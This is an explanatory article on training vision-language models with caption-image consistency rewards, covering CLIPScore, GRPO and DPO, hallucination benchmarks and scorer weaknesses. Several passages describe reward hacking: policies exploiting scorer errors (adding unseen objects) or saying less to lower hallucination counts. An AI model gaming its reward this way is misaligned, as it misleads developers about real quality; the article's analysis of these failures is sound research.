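# Caption-image consistency as a training reward for vision-language models

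## How a consistency score becomes a training reward

Caption-image consistency is how well a text about an image matches it. Researchers use it as a training reward for vision-language models, which take an image and a text as input and write text. A scorer is any model or procedure that takes an image and a text and returns a number for how well they match. It rates the model's output, and a training algorithm then makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The aim is to reduce hallucinations, which are statements about the image that the image does not support. Here, "caption" means any text that describes an image, from one sentence to several paragraphs, and "policy" means the model under training.

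### Why a model may write what the image does not show

Li, Du and colleagues (2023) describe the usual design of a vision-language model in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), a large language model produces the text, and a connecting module aligns the two. Developers first train the encoder on images and, separately, the language model on text. They then train on image-caption pairs until the language model can produce a sensible caption from the encoder's vectors. Finally, they fine-tune the whole model on instructions and questions about particular images.

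LLaVA, an open model, uses a single linear layer to project image features into the space that its language model uses for words (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023, *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*). The language model then processes the image as a sequence of extra vectors alongside the text. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the instruction and the words so far. If the preceding words alone make a continuation likely enough, the model may write it regardless of what the image shows.

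*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a captioning model that mentioned broccoli and a fork when given a photograph of food on a plate, although there was no fork. A model given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while a language model given only the preceding words predicted a fork, a spoon or a bowl. The error came from the association in language between forks and plates of food. Li and colleagues point to the same pattern in fine-tuning data, where laptops, mice and keyboards often appear in the same picture, so a laptop in the image can lead a model to mention a keyboard that isn't there.

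The language side also has far more training behind it. Sun and colleagues note that LLaVA's developers tuned it on about 150,000 synthetic dialogues about images, whereas text-only models such as Flan had more than 100 million examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, list other possible causes: training data that contains errors and lacks variety, attention to the image that fades as the response goes on, and details that the vision encoder loses before they reach the language model.

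Sun and colleagues add another cause, one that affects the choice of remedy. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate answers, but the people or programs that wrote those answers could not tell what this particular model can make out in the image. When the encoder has missed a detail, imitating an answer that includes it trains the model to guess. A reward acts on the model's own outputs instead, so it can penalize a guess that does not match the image if the scorer detects the mismatch.

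### Faithfulness and coverage

Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog asleep on a blue sofa, with an open laptop beside it and a window behind. A model generates the caption "A brown dog sleeps on a sofa next to a cat." The caption correctly describes a brown dog sleeping on a sofa. The cat is a hallucination, and the missing laptop and window are omissions.

Faithfulness is the degree to which what a text says about an image is true. Coverage is the share of what is in the image that the caption mentions. If a caption mentions a cat that isn't in the image and omits a laptop that is, the cat lowers its faithfulness and the missing laptop lowers its coverage. Either measure can change without the other. For example, the caption "A dog" is completely faithful to any image that contains a dog, but it is nearly useless because it leaves out everything else in the image.

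A caption can acceptably leave some things out. Rohrbach and colleagues observe that captions are summaries, not expected to list every object in the scene, and cite research in which visually impaired people differed over whether they wanted more coverage or more correctness. The distinction between coverage and correctness matters a great deal during training, because the easiest way for a model to make fewer false statements is to say less. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) call a fall in unsupported claims "risk suppression" when it comes from committing to less about the image. A hallucination rate alone cannot distinguish this from better use of the image, so they want coverage measured too.

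### CLIP and CLIPScore

CLIP is the most common starting point for a scorer. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which returns a single vector. The cosine of the angle between an image vector and a text vector serves as their similarity. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

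Training proceeds in batches of N matching pairs. Each image could go with any of the N texts, which gives N × N combinations, of which N are right and N² − N are wrong. With three pairs there are three matches and six mismatches; with the batch of 32,768 that Radford and colleagues used, there are over a billion mismatches. Write $v_i$ for the vector of image i, $c_j$ for the vector of text j, and $s_{ij} = \cos(v_i, c_j)/\tau$, where the temperature $\tau$ is a number that the training adjusts along with everything else. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

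$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right)$$

The fraction on the left is the probability of picking the correct text for image i from all the texts in the batch, and the fraction on the right is the probability of picking the correct image for text i. When the temperature is low, small differences in cosine similarity change these probabilities a lot. If the matching text has a cosine of 0.30 and the only other text has 0.20, the probability of picking the matching text is about 81% at the starting temperature of 0.07. It is above 99.9% at 0.01, the lowest temperature that Radford and colleagues allowed.

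CLIP is trained only to match images with their texts, as *Generative Models* (2026) also explains. The loss does not directly measure whether each word of the text is true. If no other text in the batch is about a dog on a sofa, then "dog" and "sofa" are enough to identify the match, and mentioning a cat that is not in the image raises the loss only slightly. This causes several weaknesses found in tests of such scorers. Radford and colleagues also capped the text at 76 tokens, so a caption of several paragraphs does not fit.

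Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned CLIP into a measure of caption quality. They pass the image and the caption through the two encoders, take the cosine, cut it off at zero and multiply by 2.5:

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

A cosine of 0.30 therefore gives a CLIPScore of 0.75, which does not mean that 75% of the caption is true. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and the values they saw generally ran from about zero to about 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 makes the scores easier to read by spreading them over roughly 0 to 1. The theoretical range is wider, from 0 to 2.5 (*A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, 2025).

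CLIPScore compares a machine's caption directly with the image, whereas older metrics compare it with captions that people have written for the same image. CLIPScore is attractive as a reward because it can score any caption of any picture and takes little compute. Hessel and colleagues processed roughly 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card.

### What the reward can measure

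Rewards for consistency come in three types:

- A whole-caption similarity reward gives the entire caption a single number, such as its CLIPScore.
- A claim-by-claim reward splits the caption into claims, meaning single checkable statements, and depends on how many of them a checker finds to be true of the image.
- A usefulness reward passes the caption, without the image, to a language model (the text-only reader) and depends on how well that reader can then answer questions or do some other task about the picture.

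Each method would score the dog caption differently. Whole-caption similarity combines the true dog, the false cat and the missing laptop into one score, which doesn't show which of them changed it. Claim-by-claim checking would find that the dog is brown and sleeps on a sofa but that there is no cat, so two of the three claims are true. It would not count the missing laptop. A text-only reader would give the wrong answer if asked what is next to the dog and would have no basis for answering a question about the laptop. Omissions can therefore lower the reward too, but only if the questions cover them.

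### Training on the score

Whatever the scorer, the training has a common aim. Let I be the image, x the instruction, y the output, R(I, y) the reward and $\pi_\theta$ the policy, whose adjustable numbers are $\theta$. In the form that Sun and colleagues give for learning from human preferences, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(I, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

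The expectation is the average reward over the policy's own outputs. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model, usually the policy as it was at the start of training. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without improving what the reward was designed to measure.

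**REINFORCE with a self-critical baseline.** The average reward has no simple slope that an optimiser could follow, because the policy picks discrete words and the scorer sees only the finished caption. REINFORCE gets round this by letting the policy write a caption and then changing the probability of that caption in proportion to its reward. CLIPScores are practically always positive, though, so every caption would get a push upwards, good or bad. A baseline fixes this. In the version that *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) uses, the policy writes two captions for the same image: one by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and one by beam search, which keeps several partial captions in play and returns the best. The greedy caption's score is the baseline:

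$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] \approx \left(R(I, \hat{c}_{\mathrm{beam}}) - R(I, \hat{c}_{\mathrm{greedy}})\right)\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\hat{c}_{\mathrm{beam}} \mid I)$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the policy's probability for the caption. If the beam-search caption scores 0.80 and the greedy one 0.75, the difference of +0.05 makes the beam-search caption more probable. If the beam-search caption scores 0.70 instead, the difference is −0.05 and the caption becomes less probable. The same multiplier applies to every word, so if the better-scoring caption mentions a cat that is not in the image, the word "cat" is also reinforced.

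Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the scorer before training. The policy generates two or more captions for an image, the scorer ranks them, and a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring caption form a preference pair, $y_w$ and $y_l$ (winner and loser). The usual way to learn from such pairs is to train a reward model $r$ with the loss $-\log \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and then to run reinforcement learning with $r$ as the reward. Sun and colleagues do this with human rankings.

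DPO skips the reward model by means of a little algebra. The objective above, with its penalty for moving, has a known best solution, in which the probability of an output is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$. Turned round, this says that the reward of y equals $\beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ plus a term that is the same for all outputs to the same input. The shared term cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's, and what remains is a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

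$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid I, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid I, x)}\right)$$

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser, which can happen even while both captions become less probable. The loss also doesn't depend on how strongly the scorer preferred the winner. A pair with scores of 0.80 and 0.79 counts as much as a pair with 0.90 and 0.40, unless the researchers filter out pairs with close scores beforehand.

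**GRPO.** Group relative policy optimisation goes back to scoring during training. For each input the policy produces a group of G rollouts, a rollout being one complete output sampled from the policy. The scorer gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each rollout receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The policy then maximises the average of a quantity $J_i$ over all rollouts and inputs, minus the same penalty for moving away from the reference model as before. For rollout i,

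$$J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\right)$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of rollout i in tokens and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of its token t divided by the probability at the time the policy wrote it. Clipping this ratio to a narrow band around 1 removes the incentive to change the policy too far on the strength of one batch. Sun and colleagues used an older relative of this method, proximal policy optimisation, which needs a further network (the value model) to estimate how much reward to expect. Theirs had 13 billion parameters even where the policy had 7 billion. GRPO saves that expense by using the average of the group as its expectation.

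For example, four captions of the dog photograph might have CLIPScores of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.75. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is about 0.035.

| Rollout | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.05 | −1.41 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.80 | +0.05 | +1.41 |
| D | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Some software divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation, which would give ±1.22. The best and worst captions in the example differ by 0.04 in cosine, but scores of 0.749, 0.750, 0.751 and 0.750 would give exactly the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, including CLIPScore's factor of 2.5, and leaves only each rollout's standing within its group.

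This helps when the differences are real, because the policy keeps learning after the easy gains have gone. But normalisation magnifies errors equally. If caption C scores 0.05 higher only because the scorer wrongly gives credit for a cat, it still gets the full +1.41, and the policy learns to add cats to its captions. The risk is greatest when the four captions are about equally good, since most of the spread in their scores may then be noise.

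### How researchers measure hallucination

A higher reward is poor evidence of better captions when the model was trained to increase that reward. Researchers therefore use separate tests, four of which recur in this literature.

**CHAIR** (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from Rohrbach and colleagues, counts objects in captions. It relies on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have marked 80 kinds of object. A program picks out the object words in a caption, maps synonyms to COCO's categories ("player" becomes "person") and checks them against the object labels and the captions that people wrote for the image. Two rates come out:

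$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Lower CHAIR scores are better. The dog caption mentions a dog, a sofa and a cat, so its CHAIR_i is 1/3, and its only sentence counts as hallucinated. Recent papers often compute CHAIR_s over whole captions instead of sentences, so one hallucinated object counts as much in a long description as in a short sentence. *Look Carefully* (2026) follows a set-up in which the model describes 500 randomly chosen COCO images, with the same prompt asking for detail each time.

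Keeping the prompt's wording fixed matters. Li and colleagues found that CHAIR values could double between two prompts with nearly the same meaning, partly because one produced longer captions. CHAIR also ignores colours, counts, positions, actions and any object outside the 80 COCO categories. If the model had called the sofa red or invented a lamp, which is not one of those categories, the score would be the same. CHAIR doesn't penalize omissions either, so *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) also reports an F1 score, which combines the correctness of the objects mentioned with the share of real objects found.

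**AMBER**, from Wang and colleagues, has 1,004 images with fuller annotation, including background objects such as floors and carpets. For free descriptions it has four measures. Let M be the objects that the response mentions, A the objects that annotators found in the image, and H a list of absent objects that a model might well imagine there:

$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|M \cap A|}{|M|} \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|M \cap A|}{|A|} \qquad \text{Cog} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}$$

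The fourth, Hal, is 1 for a response with any hallucinated object and 0 otherwise. If the annotators had listed the dog, the sofa, the laptop and the window, the dog caption would have a CHAIR of 1/3, a Cover of 2/4 and a Hal of 1. The bare caption "A dog" would score 0 on both CHAIR and Hal, but its Cover of 1/4 would show that it leaves out three of the four listed objects. Of these tests, Cover is the most direct check on coverage, but it is not part of the combined AMBER Score, which averages 1 − CHAIR with the F1 on a set of yes-or-no questions.

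AMBER tests attributes (state, number and action) and relations only in those questions, where "relation" means only whether two objects are in direct contact. In a free description, it does not penalise a wrong colour. It also does not penalise an invented object whose name is not on the benchmark's list of annotated objects, because the program drops such words before it counts.

**POPE** (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), from Li and colleagues, asks a model whether a given object is in the image, instead of using captions. The standard version has 500 COCO images with six questions each, three with the answer "yes" and three "no". The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, by popularity (the most frequent in the collection), or adversarially (those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image). A cat would be a natural adversarial choice for a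 picture of a dog on a sofa. The main metric is F1, and a model that always answers "yes" gets 67%, so middling scores are less impressive than they seem.

POPE tests only whether objects are present, and a model that answers such questions correctly might still hallucinate in a long description. Li and colleagues found that two models' answers agreed closely with their captions, while Sun and colleagues report that the two sometimes conflict. POPE also has labeling errors. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) re-annotated the images and judged 9.3% of the "yes" labels wrong and another 13.8% ambiguous, against 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. Their corrected version changes the ranking of models considerably. Of the 3,000 questions in each original set, it keeps 2,774 in the random set, 2,727 in the popular set and 2,684 in the adversarial set, according to *SpecLook* (2026), which reports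 results on both versions. Correcting the labels does not make the test harder, and Neuhaus and Hein note that many models already answer more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions correctly. A one-point gain on the original POPE is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

**MMHal-Bench**, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open-ended questions across eight types and twelve object topics. It covers what the object counts leave out: attributes, comparisons, counting, spatial relations, the surroundings, and questions with a false premise, such as one about the rider of a motorcycle that nobody is riding. Sun and colleagues chose questions on which one version of LLaVA hallucinated, so the set leans towards that model's weaknesses. The judge is text-only GPT-4, which is given a list of the objects in the image and a human-written answer, but not the image itself. A true detail missing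 from the human answer may therefore count against the model. With only 96 questions, each one is worth about 1% of the total. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well, and they recommend running the test alongside LLaVA-Bench, which rates general answer quality.

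## Tests of the scorers without any training

Researchers can test a scorer before training on it by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same captions, or by checking whether it scores a true caption above a false one that differs by a word or two. CLIPScore does well against human ratings but badly on many of these pairs. Which result matters more for training depends on how similar the captions are that the reward has to tell apart.

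### Agreement with human ratings

The usual measure of agreement between a scorer and people is Kendall's tau. It is the number of caption pairs that both put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Papers usually multiply it by 100. Without ties, a tau of 50 would mean that the scorer agrees with people on 75% of the pairs. Ties are common because people rate on short scales, and the variants tau-b and tau-c adjust for them in different ways.

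Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on three collections of ratings. In Flickr8K-Expert, experts made 17,000 judgements, grading captions from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors). CLIPScore reached a tau of 51.2 without using any human-written captions. SPICE, the best of the standard metrics that compare a caption with human-written ones, reached 44.9 using four or five per image. CLIPScore also led on Flickr8K-CF, which has 145,000 yes-or-no judgements from crowd workers (34.4 against 24.6 for CIDEr, another standard metric), and on Composite, which has 12,000 ratings (53.8 against 40.3 for SPICE). ViLBERTScore-F, which uses both the image and human captions, came close on Composite with 52.4, so much of CLIPScore's advantage probably comes from using the image at all.

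On Pascal-50S, CLIPScore's agreement with human raters depended on the type of caption pair. Each item has two captions, and the scorer should give the higher score to the one that most raters preferred. When one of two human-written captions was wrong, CLIPScore agreed with the raters 99.3% of the time. It agreed 70.4% of the time for two machine captions of the same image and 56.5% for two correct human captions. Guessing would give 50%. The task explains part of the 56.5% figure, because raters saw a reference caption instead of the image, and two correct captions may differ little in quality. No metric in the comparison got above 65.4% on pairs of correct human captions.

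Hessel and colleagues also tested whether CLIP had memorised the test images. They took 250 of their own photographs that had never been online, obtained two machine captions for each and chose the more accurate one themselves. CLIPScore agreed with their majority choice 86% of the time. However, they preferred the same captioning system for 81% of the photographs, so a rule that always picked that system would have done nearly as well.

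CLIPScore also measures only literal description. On news photographs, it agreed with people 65% of the time, compared with 93% for METEOR, a word-matching metric, because news captions often name people and occasions that nobody could identify from the picture. CLIPScore inherits the biases of CLIP's training data, including gender bias.

*BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) compared newer scorers on six collections. On Flickr8K-Expert, CLIPScore with a small CLIP model reached 52.3, close to the 2021 figure. EXPERT, a 13-billion-parameter vision-language model fine-tuned to grade captions, reached 56.7, and the best scorer reached 60.2. CLIPScore no longer leads, but on this test it is not far behind models nearly a hundred times its size.

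Most of these collections contain short captions. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) looked at longer ones. On COCO images, human captions averaged about 10 words and a CLIPScore of 0.782. When six vision-language models described the same images without being asked to be brief, their average caption lengths ranged from 22 to 124 words, and four of the six scored higher than the human captions. Sarto and colleagues conclude that such metrics remain reliable for long captions, but their experiment compared average scores between models and didn't check whether the score falls when a long caption contains an error.

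### True captions against nearly identical false ones

Minimal-pair tests do check this by changing one thing at a time. The table below illustrates each kind of test with an invented pair for the photograph of the dog asleep on the sofa. The scores are percentages from Gomes and colleagues for CLIPScore with a larger CLIP model (ViT-L) and for VQAScore, which uses a generative model's answer to whether the image shows what the caption describes.

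| What changes | True / false caption | Test | Chance | CLIPScore | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | a dog on a sofa / a sofa on a dog | Winoground, group score | 16.7 | 9.5 | 44.8 |
| Objects swapped | a dog in front of a window / a window in front of a dog | SugarCrepe | 50 | 61.6 | 82.9 |
| Relation replaced | a dog on a sofa / a dog behind a sofa | SugarCrepe | 50 | 70.8 | 88.3 |
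| Negation | there is no cat / there is a cat | VALSE, existence | 50 | 73.9 | 95.0 |
| Count | one dog / three dogs | VALSE, small numbers | 50 | 66.0 | 87.9 |
| Position | a laptop beside a dog / a laptop under a dog | VALSE, spatial relations | 50 | 63.4 | 82.2 |
| Absent object | a dog on a sofa / a cat on a sofa | nocaps-FOIL | 50 | 90.7 | 95.2 |

Winoground has the strictest scoring. Each item has two images and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in a different order. An item passes on the text score if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other one. It passes on the image score if each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other one. The group score requires both. Random scores would pass on text 25% of the time, because both comparisons must be correct. They would pass on the group score 16.7% of the time, because the two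 correct pairings rank above the two wrong ones in 4 of the 24 possible orders, while people pass on the group score 85.5% of the time.

A scorer can do worse than random just by favouring one caption whatever the image shows. Delisle and Perona (2026) report an example in *CompoSET*. On What's Up, which tests the positions of two objects, a small CLIP model picked the correct caption 92.2% of the time when the right word was "on" and 22.3% of the time when it was "under". A scorer with this bias tends to choose "on" for both images in an item, so it gets one right and fails the item, whereas random guessing would pass a quarter of the time.

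A training reward compares captions for a single image, so the text score is more relevant here than the group score. CLIPScore with the larger model had a text score of 30.8%, slightly above chance, while people scored 89.5%. The group score therefore makes CLIPScore look somewhat worse as a reward than it is, but CLIPScore is far below human performance on both scores.

Some Winoground items are hard for reasons that have little to do with word order. People have a group score of only 41% on a subset that the original paper, *Winoground* (2022), labels "pragmatics". *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the items need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that other items depend on small or out-of-focus objects.

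ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) is a much larger test, with more than 50,000 items. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built it from existing image collections in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. An attribution item might pair "the brown dog and the blue sofa" with "the blue dog and the brown sofa". Attribution and relation items have two captions each, so chance is 50%; word-order items have five, so chance is 20%. *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023) summarises the early results as usually better than chance but far from satisfactory. Some false captions are also odd as sentences, so a scorer may reject "the sofa is on the dog" because of the sentence itself and not the picture.

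SugarCrepe's developers tried to remove that clue by using more fluent false captions. These captions add, replace or swap objects and attributes, or replace relations. CLIPScore with the larger model does very well when another object replaces the right one (96.2%) and poorly when two objects swap places (61.6%), as one would expect from a scorer that registers which words occur but not how they fit together. Researchers have since found weaknesses in SugarCrepe too, and *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) describes it as "hackable". A later version, SugarCrepe++, adds a second true caption in different words, so that similar wording no longer indicates the right answer. CLoVe, a CLIP variant trained on altered captions, has the highest SugarCrepe score of the 14 encoders that Delisle and Perona list (84.9%), but it scores 56.1% on SugarCrepe++, below the original small CLIP's 65.5%. Another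 problem is that SugarCrepe takes its images and captions from COCO, which many of these models have trained on.

The main test of negation is NegBench, from *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025). Its developers listed what each image shows, had a language model propose related things that might be missing, and used an object detector to check that they were absent. They then wrote captions such as "a dog but no cat". In one task, the scorer picks the correct description from several options, so chance is one divided by the number of options. In the other, it must rank an image that includes one thing and excludes another among its top five results, so chance is very low in a large collection. The developers concluded that CLIP-type models do not understand negation. Gomes and colleagues report less discouraging but erratic results on the existence items in VALSE. CLIPScore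 gets about 74%, while the smaller model of LongCLIP, a version of CLIP for longer texts, gets 69.1% and the larger one gets 42.8%, which is below chance.

CLIPScore is best at detecting captions that name objects missing from the image. The FOIL test creates false captions by replacing one noun phrase with a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle". Hessel and colleagues found that CLIPScore ranked the true caption higher 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and roughly 92% for people on a similar task. On nocaps-FOIL, which extends FOIL to include objects outside COCO's categories, the larger CLIP model reaches 90.7%.

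That figure is for two captions of the same image. Gomes and colleagues also report the AUC, which is the probability that a random true caption from the whole test scores above a random false one. For CLIPScore it is only 75.1%, against 89.1% for VQAScore. Presumably some images get higher CLIPScores than others whatever the caption says. Rejecting captions below a fixed CLIPScore would therefore be risky, while ranking captions of one image is safer, at least for detecting wrong objects.

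### Newer encoders

CLIP dates from 2021, and most of the early results concern models of that generation. SigLIP and its successor, SigLIP 2, are newer, but like CLIP they are dual encoders, which produce one vector for the image and one for the text. They are trained to decide whether each image and text match, rather than to pick the matching text from all those in the batch. Delisle and Perona tested 22 dual encoders in October 2026. The table compares the small original CLIP with the SigLIP 2 model that did best on their benchmark, CompoSET.

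| Test | Chance | CLIP (ViT-B/32) | SigLIP 2 (SO400M/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe | 50 | 78.6 | 84.3 |
| SugarCrepe++ | 50 | 65.5 | 75.8 |
| BiVLC | 16.7 | 47.2 | 49.5 |
| ColorSwap | 16.7 | 8.7 | 39.7 |
| Winoground | 16.7 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| What's Up | 16.7 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| CompoSET | 16.7 | 4.4 | 13.9 |

SigLIP 2 is clearly better than CLIP, but it is still below chance on the last three tests. Delisle and Perona attribute the high scores on tests such as BiVLC and ColorSwap to the images. The two images in each item show different scenes, and about 97% of the pixels differ, so a model can often match captions to images using a difference other than the one being tested. CompoSET uses an image generator to make a single change to a scene, such as turning a red tin blue, and on average only 8% of the pixels change. It has 80 scenes with about 22 altered versions each, 1,776 in all.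 The best model scores 13.9% (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 15.5%), which is below the chance level of 16.7%.

CompoSET also tests detecting a colour separately from matching it to the right object. When an edit changes the colour of one object, as in "a green sofa" for the dog photograph, the 22 encoders score between 17.2% and 52.4%. When it swaps the colours of two objects, as in "a blue dog on a brown sofa", both colours appear in both captions, and 21 of the 22 encoders score 5.8% or less.

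Delisle and Perona's results warrant caution because the images are synthetic and a single author reviewed all of them. More importantly for training, their headline results are group scores, which also require the model to tell two nearly identical images apart, and a reward never has to do that. Some of the failures may only be failures to tell the images apart, so the results don't show exactly how often SigLIP 2 would put two captions of one image in the wrong order.

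### Why small changes barely move the score

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the problem to CLIP's training task, in which a couple of nouns are usually enough to pick the matching text out of the batch. Word order would matter only if the batch contained both "a dog on a sofa" and "a sofa on a dog", which almost never happens. A model that treats the caption as a bag of words therefore does nearly as well in training as one that represents who is doing what to whom. SigLIP's loss changes how the model compares texts but not which texts are in the batch, so it doesn't remove this cause.

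Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed fixing this by adding such texts to the batch. The best-known example is NegCLIP, a CLIP model trained on captions with swapped phrases. Delisle and Perona report that it scores 7.0% on CompoSET. The original CLIP of the same size scores 4.4%, so NegCLIP did improve, though not by enough to be useful. Delisle and Perona instead compare it with another CLIP model, which scores 7.8%, and conclude that the method does not carry over to altered images. But that model has a finer image encoder and different training data.

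More detailed captions seem to help more. DreamLIP, which was trained on several pieces of a long description that a vision-language model wrote for each image, is the only one of the 22 encoders to exceed chance on swapped colours, with 18.6%. *Long Story Short* (2025) finds that understanding long captions and understanding how their parts fit together reinforce each other. *No Hard Negatives Required* gets good results on both versions of SugarCrepe by fine-tuning SigLIP on ordinary captions, without any false ones. But there may be a limit to what better data can do. Delisle and Perona cite theoretical work arguing that, under assumptions that fit CLIP, a single vector cannot preserve content, attributes, positions and negation at once.

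Length causes two further problems. Papers on scoring usually give the limit of CLIP's text encoder as 77 tokens, one more than Radford and colleagues' figure, and text past the limit has no effect on the score. Gomes and colleagues built a test in which the error always comes after token 77. CLIPScore gets 0% on it, with an AUC of exactly 50%, because the two captions are identical up to the cutoff and so get identical scores, and a tie does not count as correct. If a model writes three paragraphs about the dog photograph and puts the cat in the third, the cat does not lower its score. LongCLIP, which has a higher limit, gets 67% to 69% on the test.

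Within the limit, each error makes up a smaller share of a longer caption. CompoSET has captions of three lengths with the same edit in each. Between the short captions (typically 4 tokens) and the long ones (25 tokens), the share of tokens that differ falls from 38% to 9%, and the best SigLIP 2 model's score falls from 14.6% to 12.4%.

The image can cause trouble as well: writing that appears inside it, or deliberate manipulation of its pixels, can distort the score.

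### Scorers built on generative models

A dual encoder turns the caption into a vector without access to the image, and only then compares the two. A generative vision-language model processes both together, so each word can be interpreted in light of what is in the picture. VQAScore makes use of this in a simple way. It puts the caption into a question and takes the probability that the model's answer is "yes":

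$$\text{VQAScore}(I, y) = P(\text{“Yes”} \mid I,\ \text{“Does this figure show } y\text{?”})$$

The model doesn't have to generate any text, because one pass through the network gives the probability of "yes". For "a sofa on a dog", the question is whether the image shows a sofa on a dog, and a competent model should give "yes" a low probability. The score is still a single number for the whole caption, so it doesn't identify the false part. It also doesn't obviously penalize omissions, since "yes" is the correct answer for "a dog" too.

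Gomes and colleagues' figures let us compare the scorers' benefits with the computation they need. The middle column shows the computation for one score, in billions of arithmetic operations (GFLOPs).

| Scorer | Parameters | GFLOPs | Flickr8K-Expert (tau) | SugarCrepe (%) | Winoground group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, ViT-B | 0.15 billion | 7 | 52.3 | 77.1 | 8.5 |
| CLIPScore, ViT-L | 0.43 billion | 84 | 54.7 | 79.7 | 9.5 |
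| BEiTScore, large | 0.67 billion | 297 | 60.2 | 88.7 | 34.5 |
| VQAScore | 11.5 billion | 3,742 | 41.0 | 92.0 | 44.8 |
| EXPERT | 13.4 billion | 9,317 | 56.7 | 89.7 | 28.3 |

VQAScore fixes much of this problem. It raises the Winoground group score from about 9% to 45% and gets 86.1% on errors after token 77. But it is still far below people on Winoground, and it needs about 500 times as much computation as the small CLIPScore. In a training run that scores eight captions for each of 10,000 images, the computation is considerable with VQAScore and trivial with CLIPScore. BEiTScore is a compromise that also processes image and text together, but in a much smaller network that needs about a thirteenth as much computation as VQAScore. Its developers trained it on captions that a language model had altered, as well as on shuffled and repetitive ones.

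Large general models are not always good scorers. GPT-4o gets only 66.7% on SugarCrepe in the same comparison, less than the small CLIPScore. Delisle and Perona tested three commercial models on 200 CompoSET items, asking each to choose between two options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 42.5%, three times the score of the best dual encoder, but Gemini 2.5 Flash (12.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.0%) did no better than the encoders. The order of the options also had a large effect. When picking an image for a caption, Gemini was right 76.5% of the time if the correct image came first and 30.0% if it came second. Delisle and Perona therefore asked every question in both orders, which required eight calls per item.

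Negation is also difficult for generative models. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions, each a negated version of an existing question. The models did substantially worse on these than on the originals. Performance fell as model size increased, then rose again only for the largest models.

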